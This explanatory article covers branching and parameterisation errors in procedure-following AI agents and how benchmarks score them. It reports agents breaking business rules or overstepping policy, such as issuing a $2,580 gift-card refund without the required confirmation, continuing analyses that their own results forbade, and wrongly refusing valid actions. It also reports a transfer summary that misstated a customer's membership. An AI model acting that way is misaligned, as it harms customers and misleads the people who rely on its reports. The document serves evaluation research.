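# Branching errors and parameterisation errors in AI agents that carry out long procedures

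## What are branching errors and parameterisation errors?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. In business settings, the task often comes with a standard operating procedure (SOP), a prescribed set of steps and conditions. An agent makes a branching error when it takes the wrong path at a point where the procedure offers more than one, for example by refunding a customer whose claim should have gone to a manager. It makes a parameterisation error when it takes the right step with the wrong inputs, for example by sending the claim to the manager under somebody else's order number.

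### How an agent takes a step

The model chooses which tools to call, and the developer's application runs them. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this process in five steps. The application sends the model a request together with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments (the input values for that call). The application runs the corresponding code, then sends the output back to the model in a second request. The model either gives its final answer or makes another call, and the cycle continues for as long as the task requires. Some systems instead have the model write out the whole workflow before anything runs. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the step-by-step loop. A trace is the record of a run, with its tool calls, arguments and results in order.

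The model gets its information about a tool from the tool's definition. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a definition includes a name, a plain-text description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for the expected inputs. One of its examples is a weather tool that requires a location and accepts an optional unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit. This schema rules out kelvin as the unit, but it would still accept Paris as the location when the user had asked about Lyon.

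Each pass through the loop therefore contains two choices. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the ways agents fabricate or misjudge things, write them as separate functions:

- tool = Select(belief, plan, candidate tools)
- action = Call(belief, plan, tool)

"Belief" is the agent's internal picture of the situation, and "plan" is what it intends to do next. The selected tool is an input to the second function, so a mistake in selection carries over into the call, but a mistake in filling in the call does not change the selection. Both functions also depend on the belief, which the survey includes because an agent cannot observe the true state of its environment directly. A false belief can therefore cause either mistake, or both.

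### The procedure as a graph

*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) includes a complete customer service procedure from the Indian online retailer Flipkart for sellers who ask why their product listing is blocked. The agent first checks the seller's account. If the account is still being set up, the agent shows a message and stops. Otherwise it asks for the listing number and checks the listing's status. If the listing is active or inactive, the agent shows a message and stops. If it is blocked, the agent checks the reason and then further conditions, the last of which determines whether it opens a ticket for reactivation or tells the seller why the block stands. Every step is either an exchange with the user or a request to another program, and the rest of the procedure's text consists of conditions.

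Other procedures are much longer. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contains 397 tasks built from 23 business scenarios in the logs of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The specifications average 5,040 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The wide procedures among them have about 58 end points each, with more than ten options at some steps.

A graph represents this structure compactly, with each step as a node and each permitted move between steps as an edge. *SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attaches a condition to every edge, either an IF or an unconditional ALWAYS. This condition is a guard, which must hold before the agent may take that path. A decision point, or fork, is a place where more than one next step exists and a condition determines which is right. In *SOP-Agent*, several guards can hold at once, and the agent then follows every branch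 whose guard holds. If the guards are mutually exclusive, each case has one correct sequence of steps, called its reference path.

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, write the graph as G = (V, E, Φ), where V contains the steps and end points, E the permitted moves and Φ the tests on earlier results. Their procedures come from industrial quality control. One guard decides whether a measuring instrument, or gauge, is good enough for the analysis to continue:

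(gauge share of study variation ≤ 0.30) and (number of distinct categories ≥ 5)

The first quantity measures how much of the variation in the data comes from the instrument, and the second measures how finely the instrument can distinguish between parts. The agent has to compute both before it can decide which branch to take. If either test fails, the procedure requires the agent to take a different route or stop, and stopping is then a correct outcome.

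An agent makes a branching error when it takes a next step that the graph's guards do not allow, given the true facts of the case. It makes a parameterisation error when it takes the right step with an argument that is missing, invented, badly formatted or wrong.

The words "true facts" mean that an agent's mistaken belief about the case does not excuse its choice. The words "right step" mean that the step is assessed before its arguments, since a step that should not have happened has no correct arguments to compare. Kulkarni followed this order when testing two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. Over 1,221 steps in simulated chats, GPT-3.5 chose the right next step 56.5% of the time and GPT-4o mini 97.8%. Kulkarni checked arguments only where the step was right. GPT-3.5 extracted 98.1% of those arguments correctly, and GPT-4o mini extracted all of them correctly.

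### A constructed example: the refund agent

Suppose that a shop gives its agent the following procedure. The example is invented.

1. Look up the order.
2. If the order is over 30 days old, refuse the refund.
3. Otherwise, if the amount is at most 100, refund it.
4. Otherwise, escalate the order to a human colleague.

A customer asks for a refund on order 5107, which is 12 days old and cost 140. The order is too recent to be refused but too expensive to be refunded automatically, so the reference path is to look up order 5107 and then escalate order 5107.

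| After the look-up, the agent... | Step | Arguments | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| escalates order 5107 | right | right | none |
| refunds 140 on order 5107 | wrong | true to the order | branching |
| refuses a refund on order 5107 | wrong | true to the order | branching |
| escalates order 5170 | right | wrong number | parameterisation |
| escalates without an order number | right | missing number | parameterisation |

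The table includes refusal because an agent can make a branching error by refusing a valid action as well as by taking a forbidden one. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail in their environments, divides what it calls domain rule violations into the same two types. In one, the agent does something that a rule forbids, such as modifying a flight that nobody may modify. In the other, it wrongly concludes that a rule forbids a valid action, such as when it tells a customer that an eligible ticket cannot be upgraded.

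The distinction matters because the two errors leave different evidence. A branching error can consist entirely of well-formed calls that succeed, so an evaluator has to check the agent's choice against the facts of the case, preferably by testing the same fork with cases that call for opposite choices. A parameterisation error is a wrong value in a call, so the evaluator has to compare each argument with the one the case required.

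### Two hard cases

In the first hard case, the agent looks up order 5107, misreads the amount as 14 instead of 140, and issues a refund. This is a branching error under the definition because the guard concerns the true amount. But the agent took the wrong branch because it misread the amount. It applied the rule correctly to the misread amount, so restating the rule more clearly would not have helped.

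This happens often enough to affect any count. Peng and colleagues recorded 548 wrong decisions in October 2026 across 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and 111 of them followed a wrong value. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labels each of 170 failed runs with the first failure from which the agent did not recover, and has a separate category for misreadings. Misreading a tool's output accounted for 20.5% of the failures in retail customer service, where the agent was GPT-4o, and for about a third in each of the other three groups of tasks. Some misreadings spoil an argument or a final answer rather than leading to a wrong branch. But a large share of failures can change category depending on whether an analyst records the wrong choice or the misreading behind it, and distinguishing the two requires further tests, such as a rerun with the correct value supplied.

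The second hard case comes from the design of the tools. Suppose the shop uses a single tool, "resolve_order", for both refunding and escalating. It takes an order number and an action, either "refund" or "escalate". The agent calls it with order 5107 and "action=refund". A scorer who compares tool names finds the right tool with one wrong argument and classifies the mistake as a parameterisation error, although the customer gets the same improper refund as before.

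Anthropic advises developers to use this design, grouping related operations into a single tool with an "action" parameter. Its reason is that fewer tools make selection less ambiguous. Ye and colleagues encountered the same difficulty with their system, which normally uses the function an agent calls to infer which branch it has chosen. This fails when two branches call the same function or when neither calls one, as when the agent is choosing between two messages to the customer. In both cases, they have the model first choose among dummy functions with names like "explore_subtree_A", which makes the choice of path visible.

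A workable rule is to classify a value by its role in the procedure, not its position in the call. If a guard determines which value is right, a wrong choice is a branching error even when the value is passed as an argument. In "resolve_order", a guard determines the action but not the order number, so a wrong action is a branching error and a wrong order number is a parameterisation error. The rule also works for a procedure that grants full refunds up to 100 and half refunds above that. For an order of 140, refunding the full amount would be a branching error, while refunding 71 instead of 70 after correctly deciding on half would be a parameterisation error.

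### Failures that belong to neither kind

Agents also fail without taking a wrong path or giving a wrong input. For example, an agent may look up order 5107 four times in a row. *ToolScan* (2024), an early catalogue of tool-use mistakes, lists repeated calls separately from errors in arguments. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such loops from continuing after the task is complete and from stopping too soon.

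Stopping early can be a branching error, because a procedure can include paths that end the case. An agent that wrongly refuses the refund on order 5107 has chosen such a path. If the agent instead looks up the order and then does nothing more, it has chosen no path, so the failure fits neither definition. Malformed output also fits neither definition if the application cannot read it as a tool call, because the agent has taken no step and supplied no argument to check. If the application can read the call but the order number is in the wrong format, the agent has made a parameterisation error.

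A skipped check may not count as either kind of error. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refunds a duplicate charge with the correct tool, charge and amount, but without first establishing that the charge was a duplicate or that the refund conditions held. Similarly, the shop's agent might refund a recent order for 40 without looking it up. The guard holds on the true facts and the arguments are right, so this is neither a branching error nor a parameterisation error, although skipping the look-up would have led to an error if the order had been for 140. Catching the skipped look-up requires a separate check that it came before the refund. In the paper's tests of single-action tasks with this kind of requirement, ten combinations of model and surrounding software, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 31% to 61% of cases. The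 failures included wrong actions and unfinished investigations as well as skipped checks.

### What other studies call them

Neither "branching error" nor "parameterisation error" is a standard term. The nearest equivalents in the literature cover somewhat different ground.

| Work | Nearest to branching error | Nearest to parameterisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (survey of hallucinations) | tool selection hallucination | tool calling hallucination |
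| Liu and colleagues | control path | required arguments |
| Peng and colleagues | routing | computation |
| Wang and colleagues | route blindness | calculation error |
| Barke and colleagues | instruction/plan adherence failure | invalid invocation |
| *Aegis* | domain rule violation | no close match |
| *ToolScan* | no close match | incorrect argument value, name or type |

In the survey, "tool selection hallucination" means choosing a tool that does not exist or is irrelevant to the task. The agent that refunds order 5107 does neither, since the refund tool exists and suits the request, and only the shop's rule forbids the refund. Wang and colleagues use "route blindness" for skipped steps as well as wrong branches, and "calculation errors" for slips in arithmetic or in reasoning about time, wherever they occur. They also allow one answer to carry several labels. They gave 403 labels to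 the 268 wrong answers that DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking produced in a valid format when tested in 2025, so their error counts overlap.

Barke and colleagues use "invalid invocation", the narrowest of these terms, only for malformed inputs, missing arguments and values that fail validation against the tool's schema. They found none in three of their four groups of failed runs, and 2.2% in the fourth. A call that escalates order 5170 instead of 5107 would not count, because it is valid in form, so these figures do not show that agents rarely supply wrong inputs.

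## How is an agent's choice of path scored?

An evaluator can compare an agent's whole trace with the reference path, score each decision point separately, or check only the final state of the records the agent works on. These methods often give different results for the same run.

In the earlier example, order 5107 is 12 days old and cost 140, so the agent should look it up and then escalate it. This time, the shop also has a tool for reversing refunds. In the table below, the trace passes if it has the same calls as the reference path, with the same arguments and in the same order. The decision passes if the agent's first choice of path was to escalate. The end state passes if a human colleague has order 5107 and the customer has no refund.

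| What the agent does | Whole trace | Decision | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks up 5107, escalates 5107 | pass | pass | pass |
| looks up 5107, refunds 140 | fail | fail | fail |
| looks up 5107, refunds 140, reverses the refund, escalates 5107 | fail | fail | pass |
| looks up 5107 twice, escalates 5107 | fail | pass | pass |
| escalates 5107 without looking it up | fail | pass | pass |
| looks up 5107, escalates 5170 | fail | pass | fail |

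Comparing the whole trace rejects every departure, even the harmless second look-up. The end-state check accepts the reversed refund, although the agent paid out money without the required approval. Only the decision column distinguishes the refund of 140, a branching error, from the escalation of order 5170, a parameterisation error. But it also passes the agent that escalated without looking, which could not have known that escalation was right.

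### Comparing the whole trace

A strict comparison works only where the procedure allows exactly one sequence of steps, and many procedures allow several. An agent can make four independent checks on a purchase in 24 sequences, and a strict comparison with one of these fails the other 23. The evaluator can avoid this by specifying only the orderings that matter, such as a look-up before a refund, and accepting any trace that follows them.

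Where the procedure offers a real choice of paths, the evaluator can list every acceptable path or have a program test each step against the guards in the graph. Testing against the guards is more practical when there are many paths, but each guard has to be precise enough for a program to evaluate, such as "if the amount is at most 100" rather than "if the customer is upset".

How an extra call should be scored depends on what it does. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the user. A second look-up is a read and only takes time, while a second refund is a write and costs the shop money. An evaluator can therefore require the agent's writes to match the expected ones, and record extra reads as inefficiency. Reads still need their own check, because looking up another customer's order could breach that customer's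 privacy without changing any record.

A looser comparison treats the expected and performed actions as two sets. Expected actions that the agent did not perform are missing, and performed actions outside the expected set are excess. In the reversed refund, nothing is missing, but the refund and its reversal are both excess. This comparison ignores sequence, so it would pass an agent that refunded an order before looking it up.

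Counting only the missing actions can be misleading. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. In the airline tasks, GPT-5 and Mistral left out a similar number of expected actions per run (0.30 and 0.28 on average), but GPT-5's actions complied with the airline's policy in 84% of runs and Mistral's in only 36%.

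An excess action can also belong to a valid path that the benchmark's designers did not foresee. In one τ-bench run, a simulated customer asked GPT-5 to cancel a basic economy ticket, then change its date, then add insurance. The agent correctly refused all three requests and offered a new booking for $186, which the airline's policy allows. But the task required the database to stay unchanged, so completing the booking would have cut the score from 1 to 0. The run passed only because the customer's message accepting the offer also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent never got a turn to book.

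The same task included two narrower tests, which checked that the agent did not cancel or change the old reservation. The new booking would have passed both. Narrow tests of what the policy forbids allow unforeseen paths that a comparison of the entire database would reject.

### Scoring one decision at a time

The evaluator scores a decision by working out which path the guards require given the true facts and comparing it with the agent's choice. The choice can come from a full run, or the evaluator can start the agent at the decision point with the earlier steps already done correctly. Starting there prevents earlier mistakes from affecting the choice, but it does not test whether the agent would have reached that point on its own.

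SOP-Maze, the Meituan benchmark, comes close to this second approach. The model receives a procedure and a case, usually a conversation with a customer, and gives one answer without calling any tools. Free-text replies are hard to score automatically, so Wang and colleagues number the replies that the procedure provides and require the model to give a number along with its own wording. A program compares the answer with the reference. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer in a valid format earns 0.2, and an answer in an invalid format earns 0.

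The second version of the benchmark, which Wang and colleagues released in January 2026, divides its 397 tasks into 3,422 subtasks, or between eight and nine per task on average. Of the 23 procedures, 13 are wide, with many options but at most three levels, and ten are deep, with long chains of conditions. The first version, from October 2025, reports results for 18 models, all of which newer models have since replaced. Selected results follow, with scores multiplied by 100.

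| Model | Overall | Deep | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 46 | 64 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 44 | 60 | 32 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking | 43 | 58 | 31 |
| o3-mini (high) | 40 | 54 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 51 | 26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 36 | 20 |

All 18 models scored higher on the deep procedures than on the wide ones. The credit for format makes this gap look smaller than it is, because a model that answered every question wrongly in a valid format would still score 20. Claude Opus 4's overall score of 44 corresponds to 131 correct answers out of 397, or 33%. DeepSeek rarely produced an invalid format, so its scores of 64 on deep procedures and 32 on wide ones correspond to about 55% and 15% of answers correct.

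The two groups also differ in ways other than width, however. The wide procedures include calculating how long a service agent took to reply and finding the median number of stores in a range of dates. A model can fail these tasks through arithmetic errors alone. Scores also vary greatly within each group. DeepSeek scored 96 on one deep procedure, for food delivery, and 28 on another, for checking hotel room availability.

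Wang and colleagues sorted the three best models' wrong answers into errors in choosing a path through the procedure, handling the dialogue and calculating. Path errors include jumping ahead because the model wrongly believes that a step's conditions hold, and following a general rule where the procedure gives priority to a more specific one. Dialogue errors include taking sarcasm literally and overlooking a change of mind. For example, one customer threatens to file a complaint but ends by saying "I'll let it slide this time", and models still treat the complaint as active.

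Claude Opus 4 gave 227 wrong answers in a valid format. Of these, 151 involved a lost route, 149 involved mishandled dialogue and 60 involved a miscalculation. At least 73 must have involved both a lost route and mishandled dialogue. This overlap is unsurprising, since a model that misses the withdrawal of a complaint will probably take the branch for complaints. The labels do not record which problem caused the other.

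To look for causes, the researchers took one scenario for each type of error and simplified it in three stages. They first reduced the question to the one rule at issue while keeping the full procedure, then cut the irrelevant parts of the procedure, and finally removed the procedure entirely.

- **Lost route.** Accuracy rose sharply at the first stage and then levelled off. The full text was still in the prompt at that stage, so its length was probably not the main obstacle. Applying many rules at once was harder for the models than applying any one of them.
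- **Mishandled dialogue.** Accuracy improved only slightly and settled at around 70%, so the models had trouble understanding the customer even without a procedure to follow.
- **Miscalculation.** Claude Opus 4 started at 40% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 at 30%. With the procedure gone, all three models reached 90%, which means that they could usually do the calculation when they had nothing else to do.

Each type has only one scenario, so these results are suggestive at best. But they distinguish a model that cannot interpret a customer's words from one that can apply each rule but takes the wrong path through them.

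### Decision points the agent never reached

In a full run, an early mistake can prevent the agent from reaching later decisions. Suppose an evaluator tests the shop's agent on 100 orders, all recent and all over 100, so it should escalate them all. The agent wrongly refuses 20 of them as too old. It reaches the decision about the amount on the other 80, and escalates 72 and refunds 8. Its score at that decision depends on how the evaluator counts the 20 orders that never reached it.

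| Treatment of the 20 unreached decisions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| leave them out | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| count them as wrong | 72 / 100 | 72% |
| count them as right | 92 / 100 | 92% |

Evaluators end up with the last option when they search the traces only for forbidden refunds and treat every other run as correct, though few would choose it deliberately.

The 90% measures how well the agent chooses when it reaches the decision, and the 72% measures how many orders it handles correctly from start to finish. Both are useful, but counting unreached decisions as wrong penalises the same mistake repeatedly. If ten more decisions should have followed a wrong refusal, that one refusal would count as eleven errors. Across both decisions in this example, the agent scores 84% (152 out of 180) if the evaluator leaves out unreached decisions and 76% (152 out of 200) if the evaluator counts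 them as wrong.

Leaving them out, however, lets an agent score well while reaching very few decisions. An agent that gave up on 95 orders and escalated the other five would score 100%. The orders that reach the decision may also be easier than those that do not. The evaluator should therefore publish the number of decisions reached next to the score, and can test the missing cases by starting the agent at the decision. If the agent then escalated only 10 of the 20 orders it had refused, its success rate at the amount decision would be 82%, well below the 90% from the full runs.

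The same problem arises with whole tasks. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of procedures written by human experts, defines three rates, where n is the number of tasks, n_c the number that the agent marks as complete and n_a the number that it completes correctly:

- execution completion rate = n_c / n
- conditional task success rate = n_a / n_c
- task success rate = n_a / n

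The task success rate is the product of the other two. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and gets 90% of those right has a task success rate of 72%, the same as one that completes every task and gets 72% right. *One Step at a Time* (2026) quotes benchmark task success rates of 72.4% for Claude Opus 4 and 63.3% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, both running in a loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls. Without the completion rates, a reader cannot tell whether Sonnet finished fewer tasks or got more of its finished tasks wrong.

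### Checking only the end state

An end-state check is simple to run and accepts any path that leads to the right result. It is weakest when the right result is no change. For example, the shop's agent should refuse to refund a 40-day-old order, but an agent that does nothing would leave the records in the same state.

Procedure-Aware Evaluation, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, looks for what they call corrupt successes, which are runs that reach the expected result while breaking the rules on the way. A language model, GPT-5 in their tests, reads the policy, the expected outcome and the full transcript, and answers six questions about the run:

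- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report data from its tools accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

Each answer is 1 or 0, and the method multiplies all six by the benchmark's own score of 1 or 0. A single violation reduces a successful run's score to zero. The table below gives the percentage of runs that succeeded under each standard, with four runs per task.

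| Model | Retail, original | Retail, no violations | Airline, original | Airline, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

By this standard, between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, Mistral beats Kimi on the original score but loses to it once violations count.

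Many of these violations have nothing to do with the path. One airline customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, and then transferred her to a human colleague. The transfer call included a summary as an argument, and that summary described her as a Gold member. The run passed because the benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged.

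The question about actions comes closest to measuring branching errors, although it also covers skipped checks. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and found violations of this kind in 13 of GPT-5's 32 cases, 14 of Kimi's 36 and 23 of Mistral's 63. These make up roughly 11%, 15% and 28% of each model's successful airline runs, which is far below the headline figures but still too many to ignore.

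In one of Kimi's cases, a customer moving to a cheaper flight asked for the refund as a certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, and the agent put $2,580 on the customer's gift card without asking, although the policy requires explicit confirmation. The benchmark's reference answer also used the gift card, so the final records matched exactly.

Manual examination confirmed about 94% to 95% of the cases that the judge had flagged. It covered only flagged runs, so it does not measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and any leniency towards them would have lowered its violation count without being detected by this check.

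### Covering every outcome

No scoring method can find an error on a path that no test case requires. If every test order costs more than 100 and is recent, an agent that escalates every order to a colleague will score 100%. If 90 of 100 orders should be escalated and ten refunded, the same agent will score 90%. Scoring each outcome separately reveals the error, because the agent gets 100% on the escalations and 0% on the refunds.

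In software engineering, branch coverage is the share of branch outcomes that a set of tests exercises. The refund procedure has two conditions, one on the order's age and one on the amount, and each can be true or false. Three cases cover all four outcomes: an old order, a recent order for 40 and a recent order for 140. Orders that are exactly 30 days old or cost exactly 100 are worth adding, since an agent may confuse "over 30" with "30 or over".

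Covering every outcome of each decision takes far fewer cases than covering every path. Ten independent yes-or-no decisions in a row create 1,024 paths, but two cases can cover all 20 outcomes if every answer is yes in one case and no in the other. These two cases would miss any mistake that occurs only when a no follows a yes, so the evaluator should test more combinations wherever one decision is likely to affect another.

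A loop needs at least three test cases. Suppose the shop's agent must request a photo of each damaged item. It must decide whether another damaged item remains before each request and once more at the end, so an order with three damaged items involves four decisions. If no items are damaged, the agent should request no photos. If one is damaged, it should request one photo and stop. If several are damaged, it should request a photo of each and then stop. An agent that always requests exactly one photo would pass only the case with one damaged item.

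Tests can easily miss error-handling paths because test tools normally work. If the look-up never times out, the evaluator can't see what the agent does without order data. *One Step at a Time* notes that SOP-Bench uses tool responses prepared in advance, and an evaluator can use the same technique to make a tool fail on purpose. One test might have the look-up fail once and then succeed, to check whether the agent retries and returns to the main path. Another might have it fail every time, to check whether the agent stops retrying and hands the case over.

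Even full coverage leaves some doubt about why an agent chose correctly. An order for 40 and an order for 140 may also differ in the product, the customer's tone or the length of the conversation, and the agent may be responding to any of these rather than the quantity. Peng and colleagues address this by testing the same decision point with two sets of data that call for opposite choices.

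## Do agents change course when their own results say they should?

On the industrial tasks in DMAIC-Bench, agents usually carry on with an analysis after their own results have ruled it out. Across 13 models, agents made the right decision 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or taken another route. Much of the extra work did no harm, and the three models that also attempted a set of genomics tasks stopped correctly far more often.

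### How DMAIC-Bench works

DMAIC stands for Define, Measure, Analyse, Improve and Control, the five phases of a standard method for improving industrial processes. Peng and colleagues published the benchmark in October 2026. Its 97 tasks are grouped into 15 cases, such as keeping a coating's thickness within range. Eight cases follow the steps of real improvement projects, and seven follow routes from published quality standards. All the data are synthetic, so the researchers can calculate the right decision at every point.

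The agent works in a closed environment with Python. It requests data one batch at a time, runs its analyses and hands in two files: a list of every analysis with its results, and a written report for the plant's quality manager. The instructions list 50 statistical methods without indicating which ones the task needs, and give no thresholds. The agent has to know the rules of the discipline, for example that a process must be stable before anyone can calculate how well it meets its specification. An average task requires six analyses and three decisions.

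Of the 300 graded decisions, 248 call for going on and 52 for stopping or diverting. An agent that never stopped or diverted would therefore still score 83% if it got every decision to go on right. The researchers avoid this problem by using paired decision points, called matched forks. The benchmark's 40 forks include all 52 decisions to stop or divert and 146 of the decisions to go on.

One matched fork comes from an electronics line where inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye. A first study finds their judgements unreliable, the plant rewrites the criteria, and a second study tests the new criteria. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement with an answer key and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the lowest-scoring inspector reaches 0.60 in the second study, the agent should go on to the production records. Otherwise it should stop and recommend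 a check with an instrument, because the production records consist of the inspectors' judgements.

In one set of data, GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated that the lowest kappa was 0.94 and went on to the production records, as it should have. In another set, it correctly calculated that the lowest kappa was 0.55 and noted that the new criteria "did not validate measurement", but it ran four analyses on the production data anyway. The other 12 models also calculated the 0.55 correctly and carried on.

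### The bias towards continuing

The 13 models came from six providers and included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 95% confidence intervals were 86% to 97% for decisions to continue and 8% to 30% for decisions to stop or divert. No model stopped or diverted correctly more than 25% of the time, and none got both sides right at more than seven of the 40 matched forks.

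Agents did especially badly when a failed check meant they should switch to a different analysis rather than end the project. In a typical case, a control chart, which plots a process over time, shows that the process is unstable. The agent should then look for the cause before calculating process capability, a measure of how well the output stays within its specification. In 234 attempts at tasks that required such a detour, agents completed the correct route six times and calculated the capability anyway 216 times.

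Each model tried each task three times, but the extra attempts helped only a little. Individual models got every decision right in at least one attempt on 23% to 37% of tasks, and in all three attempts on 10% to 29%.

Two of the 40 forks show the reverse pattern. At these confirmation forks, the agent has tested an improvement and should move on if the test confirmed it or go back for more analysis if it did not. Agents correctly went back in 25 of the 26 cases where the test did not confirm the improvement, but they also ran the go-back analysis in 23 of the 39 cases where it did. A preference for the next stage of the project cannot explain this. A preference for running whatever analysis is available would fit both patterns, because the unnecessary analysis is usually a later step but at these two forks is an earlier one.

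### Wrong choices with and without a wrong value

A branching error can result from a mistaken value, as when the shop's agent misreads 140 as 14. Peng and colleagues sorted the 548 wrong decisions at failed guards by the value available to the agent.

| Value behind the wrong decision | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| correct and verified | 201 | 37% |
| wrong | 111 | 20% |
| implied the other branch | 101 | 18% |
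| never calculated | 82 | 15% |
| not reported | 51 | 9% |
| reported but unverifiable | 2 | under 1% |

Better arithmetic would not have prevented the 201 branching errors that came after a correct value, or the 82 in which the agent skipped the calculation and took a path that the true facts ruled out. Together these make up 52% of the total.

An incorrect value may have caused another 212 decisions, or 39%. Where the value implied the other branch, the agent's choice matched its own result, so the mistake was probably in the result. The 111 wrong values are harder to interpret, because a wrong value can still imply the correct branch. For example, an agent that calculates a kappa of 0.40 instead of 0.55 should still stop.

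When a decision called for stopping or diverting, agents usually got it wrong even if they had reported the correct values. They got 71 of 272 such decisions right (26%), compared with 14% of the 404 for which they had not reported correct values. Those 404 decisions may have been harder in other ways, so only a rerun with the correct values supplied would show how many errors a correct value prevents.

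In 174 of the 201 cases, the correct value appears before the forbidden analysis in the agent's list of analyses. This does not prove that the agent had looked at the value when it made its choice, since a single script can calculate both. The circuit-board run is clearer, because before Astra analysed the production data, it wrote that the measurement had failed.

### Does the extra analysis matter?

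The scorer counts any forbidden calculation as a wrong decision, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Astra begins its report on the circuit boards by warning the manager not to close the project or certify the reject rate, and labels the capability figure "not a capability certification". A manager who followed this advice would do the right thing, but the scorer still counts Astra's decision as wrong. Running a forbidden calculation on data the agent already has is more like an unnecessary second look-up than a second refund, because it causes harm only if someone relies on the result.

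To find out how often the reports relied on such results, the researchers had three certified quality experts review 60 decisions by 11 of the models. The experts did not know which model had written each report. The table gives the share of these decisions that were correct under three standards.

| Standard | Stop or divert | Go on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| no forbidden calculation | 17% | 90% | 73 points |
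| same, but excusing results that the report withheld or validly replaced | 55% | 100% | 45 points |
| experts' judgement of the decision | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The gap is smaller by the experts' judgement. Accuracy rises where the right action was to stop or divert, because many reports left out the invalid result or used a valid alternative. It falls where the right action was to continue, because some reports contained claims that their data did not support, even though the agent had taken the right path. The remaining difference is 25 points (confidence interval 6 to 42), so agents do seem to handle failed checks worse than passed ones, but by much less than the main result suggests.

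Some of the extra analysis matters. The experts estimated that the agent acted on invalid evidence in its report in 47% of the cases that called for stopping or diverting (interval 31% to 61%). An agent can also give a warning next to a result and omit it later in the same report. In one report, the agent calculated a performance index for an unstable process and warned against treating the data as a single process, but then repeated the index as a finding in the summary without the warning.

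DMAIC-Bench is also stricter than ordinary practice. It enforces the rule that a gauge must distinguish enough categories, but only 16 of 63 gauge studies in a private collection of 155 improvement projects applied that rule. No human analysts have attempted the benchmark's tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

### Changing the instructions

Some tasks require results that an agent cannot produce without violating a guard. The circuit-board task asks whether the reject rate has held steady and how it compares with the 2% limit, and an agent that stops correctly cannot answer either question. To test whether this pressure to continue explains the errors, Peng and colleagues added a paragraph to all 97 tasks stating that stopping at a failed check is a complete answer and that continuing past one earns no credit.

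GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on stopping and diverting rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy on continuing fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% on stopping and diverting and stayed at 81% on continuing. DeepSeek V4 Pro remained at 23% on stopping and diverting, where every model except Astra stayed below 50%. The figures for continuing cover all 248 such decisions, on which agents do worse than on the 146 at matched forks.

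Astra's overall accuracy fell from about 72% to 69% because decisions to continue outnumber the others by almost five to one. The overall score alone would not have shown the largest improvement in the study.

A second experiment compared five versions of the instructions on 32 paired tasks, with three attempts at each. It used Astra, the model that had responded most to the permission, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had responded least. One version replaced the permission with a rule that begins "an analysis whose precondition has failed is not to be run". Another added reminders of whether each condition held for the values the agent had declared. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

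| Instructions | Astra, stop or divert | Astra, go on | DeepSeek, stop or divert | DeepSeek, go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 21 | 81 | 19 | 78 |
| permission to stop | 70 | 70 | 19 | 79 |
| permission, reworded | 70 | 73 | 28 | 82 |
| rule | 33 | 40 | 44 | 77 |
| rule and reminders | 47 | 50 | 49 | 81 |

The rule more than doubled DeepSeek's accuracy on stopping and diverting, and barely reduced its accuracy on continuing. It halved Astra's accuracy on continuing, and Astra's gain on stopping was small enough to be due to chance. Pressure to finish therefore explains much of Astra's original problem but little of DeepSeek's. An instruction that works for one model needs testing on another before use, both in cases where the agent should continue and in cases where it should stop or divert.

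### Other paired tests of stopping

Coding agents show a similar trade-off. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents bug reports for code that already contained the fix. The five models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of the 200 tasks. The researchers also gave two of the models code with an incomplete or incorrect fix. The table shows how often each model left the code alone.

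| Model and instructions | Already fixed (should leave alone) | Partly fixed (should edit) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to fix or abstain | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 61% | 77% |
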